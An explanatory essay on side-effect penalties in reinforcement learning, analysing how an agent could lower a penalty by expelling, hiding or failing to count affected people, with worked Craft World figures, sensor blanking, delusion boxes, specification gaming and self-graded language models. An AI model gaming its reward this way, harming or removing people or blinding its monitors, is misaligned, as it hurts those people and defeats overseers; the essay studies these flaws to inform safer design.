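# How an AI agent can lower an impact penalty by shrinking the set of agents it counts

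## What is an impact penalty that counts other agents, and who is on its list?

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes its surroundings in ways its task did not require. The idea comes from research on side effects, meaning the damage a machine does while pursuing its goal because it was not instructed to avoid it. Most impact penalties measure disturbance to the environment as a whole. Some penalize harm to the people, animals and other machines around the agent, and these penalties need a list of whom to count.

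Suppose a hospital delivery robot earns points for each parcel it delivers and loses points for every second it delays someone in the corridor. It can slow down to let people pass, or it can drive down the middle until they give up and take the stairs. Taking the stairs delays them more, but the penalty counts only delays in the corridor. The two ways of driving score about the same, and the second may score better because an empty corridor is quicker to drive through. An agent can lower any impact penalty in this way if it can change whom the penalty counts.

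The acting agent is the robot, whose behaviour the penalty is meant to restrain. Affected agents are the people whose situation the robot changes. The counted set consists of the affected agents whose harm counts toward the penalty at a given moment, and removal is any change that takes an affected agent out of that set.

The research uses terms from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A state is a full description of the world at one moment, including where the robot and the people are and which doors are open. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A value function gives the total reward an agent can expect from each state onward if it follows its policy, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ. A terminal state is one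 the agent can never leave and in which it earns no more reward, so its value is zero.

### The general form and its baselines

At DeepMind, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the penalty a general form. At each step the agent receives

r(s, a) − β · d(s′, b)

Here r is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the resulting state. The baseline b is the state the penalty measures change from, d measures how far s′ deviates from b, and β sets the weight of that deviation. An agent crossing a room can walk around a vase in a few extra seconds, so a modest β is enough to protect the vase. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, so in that case the task reward should outweigh the penalty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*,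 use the same formula with λ in place of β and observe that it covers most proposals in the literature.

Most problems with these penalties have come from the choice of baseline, b. The obvious choice is the starting state, which works when only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant to show what happens otherwise. A dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating it can't be undone, so the penalty counts the meal as an irreversible departure from the starting state, and the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent it.

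An inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the actual world with the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats in that world too, so the agent receives no penalty. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase from the belt before it falls off the end. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty.

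The stepwise inaction baseline compares the present with what would have happened had the agent skipped only its last action. It penalizes each action once, which removes the agent's reason to put the vase back but also removes some good reasons to undo things. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an agent on its way to the shop opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by shutting the door. The paper therefore recommends going back to a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start of the episode.

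Lindner and colleagues conclude that neither version of inaction will do. Both either permit all undoing or discourage all of it, and doing nothing is a poor model of safety for a system that is steering a car on a highway. Researchers have gone on using the approach regardless. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a no-action baseline as a frequent choice in the side-effects literature, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends one of the best-known penalties by replacing its fixed weight with one that it recalibrates as the agent runs. (When a penalty counts agents, the date of the baseline can also settle who is on the list.)

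The deviation measure d can also miss effects on other agents. Relative reachability, the measure from the 2018 paper, averages how much harder it has become for the acting agent to reach each possible state. Attainable utility preservation, the penalty that *Calibrating Conservatism* extends, measures how well the acting agent could still pursue a range of other goals. If a robot locks a cupboard and keeps the key, its own options are intact even if other agents have lost theirs.

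*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can depend on this. The researchers based a grid world on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, who smashed a water vat to save a child inside it. In one layout, a vat with a person in it stood on the agent's shortest route. An agent with only the task reward smashed the vat to get through, accidentally freeing the person at a rate of 0.987. A side-effect penalty stopped the smashing, and the rescue rate fell to 0.003. When the researchers added a term that made the agent estimate the person's situation by imagining itself in their place, the rate rose to 0.998.

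### Putting other agents into the reward

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, gave the most explicit formula for counting others. Their setting has two stages. The acting agent works alone until it reaches a terminal state, and then other agents come in and follow fixed policies of their own. Their picture is a kitchen that students share, where the cook of the moment should think of whoever cooks next. The acting agent does not know exactly what the others want, so its designers supply a finite set of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). One V might stand for one student, or several might be rival guesses about the same student. The acting agent's reward is then

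α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) if s′ is not terminal

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · F(s′) if s′ is terminal

where r₁ is the acting agent's own task reward and F combines the others' values into one number. The weights α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 the agent is oblivious to everyone else, and with α₁ = 0 it ignores its own task reward. The extra term carries a plus sign but does a penalty's work, since anything that lowers the others' prospects lowers the acting agent's reward.

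Economists would call F an aggregator, a rule that turns many individual outcomes into one figure. Alamdari and colleagues offer three and compare them in a world where six agents, each with its own entrance, want to play with the same doll. The acting agent plays first and must decide where to leave the doll.

| Version of F | Formula | Where the doll ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Expected future return | Σ P(V) · V(s′) | As close as possible to most of the agents |
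| Worst case | the lowest V(s′) among all V with P(V) > 0 | Where the farthest agent has the shortest walk |
| Penalise negative change | Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)) | Where it was, because moving it would hurt agent 6 |

In the last row, s₀ is the starting state, which this version uses as its baseline. Because of the minimum, the acting agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than they were at the start but gains none for leaving them better off. The other two versions have no baseline and reward help as well as penalizing harm.

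Using other agents' own value functions changes the acting agent's behaviour in ways that a self-centred measure cannot. In one kitchen test, the acting agent cooked with peanuts, and the next cook had a peanut allergy. An agent that imagined itself as the next cook spent one step cleaning, which left the kitchen unusable for that cook. An agent that used the next cook's value function spent two steps disinfecting, so the next cook could use the kitchen.

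The formula's inventors point out a loophole. The formula adds the term for other agents only at a terminal state, so an agent facing a large negative sum may prefer never to finish. They prove that this cannot happen if there is no discounting, every step gives the acting agent a negative reward, and some policy does finish, because an endless run would then accumulate infinite negative reward. Outside those conditions the incentive remains. This resembles the corridor case, except that the agent avoids the point at which others are counted instead of changing who is on the list.

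A more detailed version gives each agent an index i = 1, …, n and its own caring coefficient αᵢ, and F becomes a weighted sum over i. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Alice, whose flower garden lies on the shortest path to an exit, and Bob, who wants to use the same exit. An agent with a coefficient of 0 for Alice walks over the flowers, and one with a coefficient of 1 goes around them. With a coefficient of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces Bob to take the long way too. The preprint of the original work, *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), also gives a version based only on whoever is worst off, and one for agents who act at the same time, in which the acting agent receives a share of the others' rewards at every step.

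### Craft World

The main test bed is Craft World, a small Minecraft-style grid. Two agents enter one after the other by the same door, and each has to make a box. This requires wood, a hammer and entry to a factory, which needs a key. There is only one key, and an agent can put it down in only two places. According to the preprint, an agent loses one point for every step and 12 more for carrying extra wood to the factory for the next agent, and it can't leave before making a box. It doesn't have to put the key back. When α₂ = 0, the first agent leaves with the key, so the second can never make a box. A small positive α₂ leads the first agent to drop the key off on its way to the exit.

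In Craft World, the harm is done through an object to a second agent who has not yet entered the room. A penalty that counted only the agents present at the time would miss this harm. The formula counts it because the second agent's value function was in the set V from the beginning.

### A constant index

In all of these formulas, the list is constant because the designer fixes n, the set V and the probabilities P(V) before training, and nothing in the state changes them. Suppose the first agent in Craft World could bar the entrance. The second agent would still be counted as agent 2, and its value function would give a very low value, provided it covers the state of standing outside with no box. The first agent's penalty would include that loss in full, so under the formula as written, it could not lower the penalty by shutting the second agent out.

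*Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, explicitly keeps the list constant for planning, where the agent works out a whole sequence of actions in advance. The method starts from a set of pairs, each an agent and a goal that agent could achieve in the initial state. A plan's score is the summed weight of the pairs whose goal has become unachievable when the plan ends. In the paper's example, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, in an area where a beaver wants to reach a tree or some wood and a raccoon wants to wash in a fountain. Driving straight there blocks all three goals and scores 3, while a plan that mops up some of the oil scores 1. The definition implies that carting the beaver away would score no better than hemming it in with oil, because its goals would still be on the list and would be just as unachievable.

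The objective of Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, shows how much the constant is holding up. Their AI system tries to raise an aggregate of human power,

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · Iₕ(s))

where the sum runs over a fixed set H of humans, Iₕ is the power of person h, and ξ sets how strongly the measure protects the weakest. Each person adds a positive amount inside the logarithm. Striking anybody off H would therefore raise P, however well or badly that person was doing, and with nobody left in H the score would be infinite. None of this is a fault while H stays fixed. The paper does expect trouble over population ethics and over who counts as human once such a system works "in very large contexts".

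### Where the gap opens

The convenient way for a working system to build its list is from what it currently knows. A programmer may loop over the people now in the building, those the sensors have detected, or those a learned model is tracking. Each choice replaces a fixed list with one the acting agent can influence. A programmer can also keep everyone on the list and still create the same loophole by scoring an absent person as zero. This mistake is easy to make because a terminal state has a value of zero by definition, and a person's exit looks like the end of their episode. In a world like Craft World, where an agent loses a point with each step, zero is better than anything an agent still at work can expect.

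In one published example from robot navigation, the robot's sensors determine the list. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) trains simulated robots to keep a polite distance from people. Each person the robot detects gets a field of discomfort that is strongest close up. The robot adds the fields together, takes a weighted average C over the area it can see (in the main experiments, a disc five metres in radius), and receives a reward of −15 times the change in C since the last step. Humans outside the field of view, in the paper's words, "do not contribute". The penalty worked as intended in a simulated corridor. For one of the two learning methods, the closest approach to a person averaged 0.67 metres with the penalty and 0.16 metres without it, and the robot reached its goal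 slightly more often with the penalty.

Because the reward depends on the change in C, the robot regains the reward it lost by approaching someone once that person drops out of range. It regains the same amount whether it steered clear or the person fled. This follows from the formula, but the experiments do not test whether a robot would learn to exploit it. They measure distance, intrusion, time to collision and smoothness, none of which would show that a pedestrian had to go another way.

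A person's position can also change how much they count. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) penalizes the robot less for a collision if the pedestrian was outside a zone in front of the robot, on the reasonable ground that it could not have seen a person coming from behind. The pedestrian stays on the list, but their weight depends partly on which way the robot is facing.

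All these cases involve two sets that matched while the index was constant. The affected set A contains everyone whose situation the acting agent changes. The counted set C(t) contains everyone whose harm is an input to the aggregator at time t. The penalty depends only on harm to those in C(t), so harm to anyone in A but outside C(t) adds nothing to it.

An affected agent can drop out of the counted set by leaving the environment, as when people take the stairs instead of the corridor. It can also stay in the environment but leave sensor range, as when a person steps behind a pillar or the robot turns its camera away. Or it can disappear from the model while in plain view, as when tracking software merges two people walking side by side into one. In the last two cases, the affected agent doesn't have to go anywhere, and the penalty falls even if the acting agent keeps delaying the same person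 in the same corridor.

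## When does removing an agent lower the penalty?

Whether removing someone from the counted set lowers the penalty depends on the aggregator and, for some aggregators, on how much that person was harmed compared with the others. Suppose a robot has harmed three people by 2, 3 and 10 units, where 0 means unharmed and harm cannot be negative. Each row of the table gives the penalty under one aggregator, first with all three people counted and then with one of them removed.

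| Aggregator | All three | Without the 2 | Without the 3 | Without the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 13 | 12 | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 6.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Worst case | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 |

### A condition for each aggregator

Let h₁, …, hₙ be the harms, with sum S and average m, and suppose the acting agent removes person k. If the penalty is the sum of the harms, the removal changes it from S to S − hₖ. Removing anyone the agent has harmed at all therefore lowers the penalty by the amount of that person's harm.

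Under an average, the penalty falls by

S/n − (S − hₖ)/(n − 1) = (hₖ − m)/(n − 1)

which is positive only if person k has suffered more than the average. Removing the person with a harm of 2 raises the penalty from 5 to 6.5, so the agent has a reason to keep lightly harmed people around. The saving also shrinks as the list grows. In a crowd of 101, removing somebody whose harm is 10 units above the average lowers the penalty by only 0.1.

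Removing one person lowers a worst-case penalty only if that person is the single worst-off, and the penalty then falls by the gap between that person and the next worst-off. If two people tie for worst-off, removing one of them does not lower the penalty, though removing both might. In the worst-case formula of Alamdari and colleagues, the probability that a person is there must be exactly zero, not just very low, for their removal to lower the penalty.

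These conditions apply to one removal at a time, and each removal can change which further removals would lower the penalty. In the example, removing the person with a harm of 3 first raises the average from 5 to 6. If the agent first removes the person with a harm of 10, the average falls to 2.5, and removing the person with a harm of 3 then lowers it to 2. An agent that kept removing people to lower the average would end up with only the least harmed person on its list. If the penalty were a sum or a worst case, the agent could continue until the list was empty and the penalty was zero.

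The average protects lightly harmed people only if the code divides by the number of people still on the list. If it enters a zero for the missing person and still divides by three, removing the person with a harm of 2 lowers the penalty from 5 to 4.33. Removing anyone who is harmed then lowers the penalty, just as it would if the penalty were a sum. In *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021) encountered a version of this problem while training teams whose members can drop out partway. In a small test, they had a neural network learn the mean of up to ten numbers between 0.25 and 0.75, with a placeholder in each empty slot. Placeholders of −1, 0 and 1 were workable, but 0.4 was not, because the network couldn't tell an empty slot from a real 0.4. Zero is ambiguous in the same way in a list of harms, because a person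 who is present and unharmed also scores zero.

When an agent's value function is removed, the expected-return formula, Σ P(V) · V(s′), acts as a sum if the other probabilities stay the same, and as an average if the software rescales them to add up to one.

Designers who care about fairness often give more weight to whoever is doing worst, which means that removing that person lowers the penalty by more. Alamdari and colleagues (2024), for example, suggest a generalized Gini rule, which gives larger caring coefficients to agents with lower expected returns. Suppose three people suffer harms of 10, 3 and 2, and the weights are 3, 2 and 1, with the largest weight on the greatest harm. The penalty is then 3 × 10 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 38. Removing the person with a harm of 10 moves the other two up a rank and lowers the penalty by 25, to 13. Removing the person with a harm of 3 lowers it by 4, and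 removing the person with a harm of 2 lowers it by 2. Under a plain sum, the reductions are 10, 3 and 2.

Under Heitzig and Potham's power measure, removing a person can even improve on the original score. Suppose four people each have one bit of power, meaning a sure choice between two goals, and the protection parameter ξ is 2. Each person contributes ¼ inside the logarithm, so the total is 1 and the aggregate P is 0. If one of them loses the choice, that person's contribution rises to 1 and P falls to about −0.81. Heitzig and Potham prove that no increase in the other three people's power can make up for this. But removing the powerless person from the count lowers the total to ¾ and raises P to about 0.42, which is better than the original 0. One of the measure's axioms requires that adding an all-powerful person leave P unchanged, so a missing person scores exactly as an all-powerful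 one would.

### What a zero means when values have a sign

Harms that can't fall below zero are the simple case. The formulas in Alamdari and colleagues instead add up value functions, which can be positive or negative, and removing an agent replaces its term with zero. Whether that counts as an improvement or a loss depends on whether the rewards the agent would otherwise have collected are negative or positive.

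The same problem arises in reinforcement learning when an agent can end its own run. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) analyses an idealized agent that knows exactly how its environment works. It defines death as the point after which the agent perceives nothing and takes no more actions, and proves that for an agent maximizing reward this is equivalent to a permanent state with a reward of zero. If rewards can't be negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death. If they are all negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent chooses, but here it can turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one.

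Something similar happens in trained systems. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied imitation learning, where an agent learns its reward from an expert's demonstrations. One popular reward formula can produce only positive rewards, which encourages agents to loop near the expert's path and collect reward without finishing the task. Another formula tends to give negative rewards early in training, and agents trained on it commonly ended their episodes early to avoid more of them. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, turns this into a pair of tasks that differ only in the reward, +1 per step in one and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards stopping early does well on the negative task and badly on the positive one. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023)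 questions treating the zero value at the end of an episode as "no information", because zero overrates ending if rewards are always negative and underrates it if they are always positive.

In all of this work the agent ends its own run. Extending the result to an agent that ends somebody else's run is an inference, but a small one, because a considerate agent's reward is a sum that includes other agents' values. Suppose a visitor loses 1 point per step and needs ten more steps to reach the exit, so her value is −10. If the robot throws her out and the software scores her as zero, the sum rises by 10, even if the robot never harmed her beforehand. If she earned 1 point per step instead, her value would be +10 and throwing her out would lower the sum by 10. The robot would then have a reason to keep her in the building, much as the looping imitators kept their own runs going.

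Alamdari and colleagues also give a version that counts how many agents could still start a given task. Each agent scores 1 if it could and 0 if it couldn't, so others' scores can't be negative. In their mail room example, the acting agent has to put the only key in one of three places, and five other agents may need it later. Two of them can get into Room 1, four can get into Room 2, and all five can use the common area. The acting agent puts the key in Room 1 when the caring coefficient is 1, in Room 2 when it is 5, and in the common area when it is 25. Each of these places is less convenient for the acting agent than the one before.

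With positive scores like these, expelling an agent who could have reached the key lowers the total, so the acting agent has no reason to do it. This holds only while the total still covers all five agents. Suppose the software instead spreads the probabilities evenly over whoever remains. Leaving the key in Room 1 serves 40% of the five agents, but it would serve 100% of the remaining agents if the acting agent expelled A, B and E. Choosing positive rewards helps under a sum but not under a true average, because adding the same constant to every agent's score doesn't change how far each score is from the average.

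The "penalise negative change" formula removes part of the incentive by capping each agent's score at V(s₀). For example, a visitor might start with a value of −10, and the robot might then delay her until her value is −30.

| What happens to the visitor | Plain value | With the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| The robot leaves her alone | −10 | −10 |
| The robot delays her | −30 | −30 |
| The robot delays and removes her, and she scores zero | 0 | −10 |

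With plain values, the robot gains 30 points by removing her, including 10 because she would have taken ten steps anyway. The minimum eliminates those 10 points, so the robot gains nothing by removing a visitor it has left alone. But by removing the visitor it delayed, it still recovers the 20 points it lost by delaying her. The formula therefore works like a sum of non-negative harms, where removing anyone who has been harmed lowers the penalty.

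Even that depends on how the programmer handles her absence. If her term disappears from the sum instead of staying in with V(s′) = 0, the −10 disappears too and the bonus returns. Subtracting V(s₀) from each term would prevent this, because an unharmed person would then contribute zero whether or not they were on the list.

### Expelling an agent from Craft World

These quantities have specific values in Craft World. In the version where Alamdari and colleagues have both agents act at once, the agents start in the same corner and need the same key to make their boxes. The second agent follows a fixed script, and if it needs the key and can't find it, it waits at a drop-off point for the acting agent to return the key. The second agent loses 1 point per step, plus another 100 if it fails to get a box.

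Training produced three policies, in which the acting agent leaves with the key, returns it on the way out, or waits and lets the second agent use it first. The acting agent loses 1 point by returning the key but saves the second agent 90, so returning it becomes worthwhile once the caring coefficient α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Above α₂ = 1, the acting agent does better by waiting.

Neither agent in the experiment can remove the other. The last row of the table is a hypothetical addition. It assumes an "expel" action that takes 1 point from the acting agent and ends the second agent's run after five steps, with a score of −5. The acting agent then makes its box and leaves with the key, for a total of −25. The three right-hand columns give the acting agent's combined score, which is its own points plus α₂ times the second agent's.

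| Policy | Acting agent | Second agent | α₂ = 0.5 | α₂ = 2 | α₂ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave with the key | −24 | −123 | −85.5 | −270 | −1,254 |
| Return the key | −25 | −33 | −41.5 | −91 | −355 |
| Let the second agent go first | −33 | −25 | −45.5 | −83 | −283 |
| Expel (hypothetical) | −25 | −5 | −27.5 | −35 | −75 |

Expelling beats leaving with the key once α₂ exceeds 1/118, or about 0.0085. Returning the key isn't worthwhile at that value or any higher one, because the acting agent loses the same 25 points by expelling, and expelling leaves the second agent with a better score. When expelling is possible, the two considerate policies are never optimal.

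Raising the caring coefficient, α₂, to correct for the second agent's absence would make the problem worse. Expelling the second agent beats the best of the other policies by 14 points when α₂ is 0.5, by 48 when it is 2, and by 208 when it is 10. The coefficient multiplies the recorded difference between −5 and whatever the second agent would otherwise have scored. That difference has the wrong sign because it counts expulsion as a gain, even though the expelled agent has no box, an outcome worth −100 on the experiment's own scale.

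This could happen without the designer changing any list. If the software treats expulsion as the end of the second agent's run, the original formula gives that agent a score of −5. If the software also applies the 100-point deduction for failing to get a box, the score becomes −105, and expelling the agent is worse than returning the key at every positive α₂.

### How large a departure charge has to be

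The 100-point charge works here as a departure charge, and the same reasoning shows how large such a charge must be in general. Let w be the weight on other agents' harm, which in Craft World is α₂. Let H be the harm that removal keeps out of the penalty, D the departure charge, G what the acting agent gains on its own task from the other's absence, and E the effort of removing them. Removal changes the acting agent's total by

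wH + G − E − wD

so it doesn't pay as long as

wD ≥ wH + G − E

For removal to give no advantage, the weighted departure charge (α₂D) must at least equal the weighted harm avoided (α₂H) plus the task gain (G) minus the effort (E). H and G are measured against the acting agent's best option that removes no one. Compared with returning the key, expelling the other agent leaves 28 points of harm uncounted, so H is 28. It also saves the 1-point detour but takes 1 point of effort, so G and E cancel and D must be at least 28. Compared with letting the second agent go first, H is 20 and G − E is 8, so D must be at least 20 + 8/α₂. A charge of 28 is enough at every positive α₂.

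Dividing the condition by w gives D ≥ H + (G − E)/w. Raising w strengthens the incentive to remove people if the charge is smaller than H, as in the table, and weakens it if the charge is larger. If removal helps with the task, a low weight also means that the charge has to be much larger than H. For example, if an empty corridor gains the delivery robot 5 points more than it loses by clearing people out, and w is 0.1, the charge has to exceed the harm avoided by at least 50.

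H also depends on when the designer counts the harm. If the penalty is added at every step, past harm stays in the total, and removing a person avoids only the penalty for later harm. If the designer adds up each person's harm once, at the end, and only for those still on the list, removal takes past harm out of the total as well. Suppose a person has lost 1 point a step for 50 steps and would lose 50 more points. Removing them lowers the penalty by 50 under the first method and 100 under the second.

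Lawyers and economists have studied the closely related question of how much someone who injures others should pay. *Tort Damages* (Arlen, 1998) gives the standard answer for cases where injurers pay for all the harm they cause, which is that they take the right amount of care if their expected liability equals the cost of their risk-taking to society. By that standard, D should equal the full harm that removal does to the person removed, which may be much more than H. The agent could still gain from removal, but only if G − E exceeded the weighted extra harm, a trade the designer accepted by choosing w. Because the standard applies to expected liability, the charge has to be twice as large if the software registers only half of all departures.

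A single fixed charge is the obvious thing to write into the code, and it is easy to make it too small. Suppose the acting agent harms someone by 1 unit per step indefinitely, with a discount factor of 0.99, which Kostrikov and colleagues call a standard value. The total harm is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

Removing the person lowers the penalty by 80 even after a departure charge of 20, because the harm of 1 per step adds up to 100 after discounting. The charge is enough only if the person would have left within about 22 steps anyway, since the discounted harm passes 20 by the 23rd step. With a discount factor of 0.95, the charge would exactly offset the harm, and with a factor of 0.999 it would fall short by 980. Without discounting, no finite charge can offset a harm that never stops.

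Discounting also affects the charge itself. If the designer gets the amount right, at 100, but the software enters it at the end of an episode 100 steps later, it is worth only about 37 at the moment of removal. A charge of 1 for every step of absence avoids both difficulties, because it shrinks at the same rate as the harm it replaces. (Working out what that rate should be for a real person is harder.)

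China's road accident compensation rules had a similar gap between a one-off payment and a continuing one. *Deadlier Road Accidents?* (Aney and Ho, 2018) describes the rules that took effect in 2004. A driver who killed someone under 60 owed 20 times the local annual income, plus half a year's income for the funeral. A driver who left the same person totally disabled owed the same 20 years' income, plus medical bills and up to 20 years of nursing. Press reports claimed that some drivers were deliberately killing people they had hit, because a death was cheaper.

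Aney and Ho looked for this in provincial data from 2000 to 2007, using fires as a comparison group. After a new traffic safety law, accidents and casualties fell, but deaths per accident rose. Injuries per accident also rose, though they would have fallen if drivers had been killing the people they injured. Deaths per accident rose no more in provinces with expensive health care, where drivers would save the most if a victim died, and the death rate in accidents involving pedestrians and cyclists did not go up. Aney and Ho found no evidence that the incentive explained the deadlier accidents. But drivers have reasons not to kill that aren't in a compensation formula, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent trained on the formula alone would behave.

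## How can an agent that is still there go uncounted?

A departure charge works only if the software detects that somebody has left, and a person can drop out of the count without leaving. Whether this can happen depends on what inputs the designer gives the penalty.

A state-based penalty takes the true state of the world as its input. The penalties in Craft World are state-based, because the designer can look up the position of every agent and object in the simulator. An observation-based penalty, such as the politeness reward for navigating robots, takes sensor output. A physical robot has to use observations, because nobody can look up the true state of a real place such as a hospital.

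In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) distinguish the reward the designer intends, which depends on the state, from the reward the agent receives, which depends on an observation. They call an action task-focused if it affects observations only by changing the state. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that task-focused actions yield at most some r below 1 on average, and that another action, available in every state, always produces an observation that gives a reward of 1. Africa and Ting prove that the policy that maximizes the received reward then always takes this other action, which yields on average at least 1 − r more than any task-focused action.

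An impact penalty gives its highest reward when no harm is recorded. A robot that can't do its rounds without delaying somebody always incurs a small penalty, which it can avoid entirely by blanking the penalty's sensor. But the proof assumes that the penalty is the whole reward. A delivery robot also earns points for parcels, so blanking the sensor increases its total reward only if the penalties it avoids are larger than the reward it loses by working without the sensor.

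### Looking away, blocking the view and moving people

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the best-known example of this failure, an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any messes and so "might simply close its eyes". They traced the problem to tasks where the agent can confirm success only through imperfect perception. They also warned that capping the reward doesn't help, because a robot that shuts its eyes doesn't need to earn more than the ordinary maximum.

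Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) had given the idea a general form with a "delusion box", which sits between an agent and the world and rewrites the agent's observations according to a program the agent chooses. An idealized agent that maximizes reward sets the box to show the top reward at every step. It does this at the latest when it puts the probability that the box exists above 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward it expects without the box (for r̄ = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.67). Agents that seek a goal or try to predict their next observation also use the box. An agent that seeks knowledge doesn't rely on it, because the agent learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

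The reward maximizer in this analysis replaces only its reward and still receives all its other information about the world. Similarly, a robot that could edit only the penalty's input would still see where it was going.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) tried to define where tampering begins. The relationship between the world and the reward function's input always varies a little, for example when an agent turns its head. They count a change as tampering if it moves that relationship outside the range the designers intended. In their grid world, an agent earns reward for each diamond it observes in a goal area, and it can add fake diamonds to its observations, like small pictures taped to a camera lens.

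Under this definition, a delivery robot that tapes over its camera is tampering. A robot that turns its camera to the wall probably isn't, because it has to turn its camera to navigate. A robot that drives at someone until they back out of range isn't tampering either, because its camera still works as intended and only the person has moved. The penalty falls by the same amount in all three cases, so a safeguard that detected only tampering would miss the last two.

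Everitt and colleagues also point out that an agent has some reason to keep its observations accurate if it acts on the same observations that determine its reward. That reason disappears when the sensors are separate. A robot that steers by its own camera but is penalized based on ceiling cameras can block the ceiling cameras without doing worse at its task. Using one camera for both purposes helps only to the extent that the task requires an accurate view. The robot needs to see people in front of it, but it doesn't need to see the people it has just squeezed past.

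Sometimes the penalty depends on what another person sees, as when a nurse reports the robot whenever it gets in somebody's way. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) covers AI assistants whose human partners can't observe the whole state. It defines interference as an action that leaves the human with less information about the state than another available action would. By this definition, a robot that switched off the corridor lights as it passed the nurse would be interfering, even if its own cameras still worked.

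Researchers have since trained agents that take shortcuts like these. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a version of the office-cleaning example with four dirty cells and a bin. The agent can carry dirt to the bin or throw a rug over it, and a simple sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty. An agent trained on the sensor's count scored 23 out of 24 and never delivered any dirt to the bin. Osei then subtracted 2 points whenever the agent covered dirt or finished an episode still carrying some, and added demonstrations of proper cleaning to the training. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four loads. The experiment used only one layout, and Osei could write the penalty because there were only two ways to fool the sensor and the software could detect both directly. To use the same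 fix, the designer of a hospital robot would need a list of all the ways the robot could lose sight of a person.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, found that agents can abandon a task for a shortcut even when doing so earns them less reward. The agents had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They also earned a small reward for relieving simulated needs, which could total at most 0.75 per episode. Without a shortcut, agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs. When Metoyer added a button that reset the needs to zero, they learned it in 2 of 80. Yet the best policy was to press the button once or twice and still finish the task, which earned more than any policy that gave up on it. Subtracting 0.01 from the reward for each press hardly helped, with 3 successes in 20 runs, while subtracting 0.1 restored the task in every run. The conditions for when removal benefits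 an agent assume that it finds its best policy, so they can miss removals that a trained agent will carry out anyway.

Africa and Ting trained two small language models on three tasks. In one condition, each model wrote the observation itself by grading its own work, and that grade was its reward. On summarization, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside evaluator setting the reward, accuracy was about 0.20. An agent that had to report whom it had inconvenienced, and lost points for each name, would have a similar incentive to leave names out.

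### Losing a person inside the model

An AI agent can fail to count a person who is in full view of its working camera. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) distinguishes observing a side effect from recognizing it as one. It cites a news story about a robot vacuum cleaner that "ate" a South Korean woman's hair as she slept. The vacuum's sensors presumably registered the hair, but its software did not identify it as attached to a person.

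Software that looks for people usually gives each candidate a confidence score and discards those below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a person who scores 0.55 counts in full, while one who scores 0.45 doesn't count at all. If scores are lower in poor light, the robot gets a smaller penalty for delaying people in dim corridors. Through trial and error, it could learn to prefer those corridors without tampering with a camera or knowing what a threshold is.

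Tracking software also labels each person so that it can add up their harm over time. Suppose a robot delays a woman by 40 seconds, loses sight of her behind a trolley, and then delays her by another 40 seconds after the software has given her a new label. If she is the only person on the list, her delay now looks like 40 seconds each for two people. The sum is still 80, but the average and the worst case have both fallen from 80 to 40. If the software also deletes the old label, the sum falls to 40 too. (Tracking named individuals over time is the natural remedy, with difficulties of its own.)

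The designer also has to tell the software what a person is. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) considers agents that learn their own model of the world, so their designers can't know in advance how that model will represent people. The designer has to supply a specification, such as a description or a set of images, for the software to match against what the agent has learned. Hibbard warns that the specification may match nothing. A penalty for harming people would then be zero, however many people were present.

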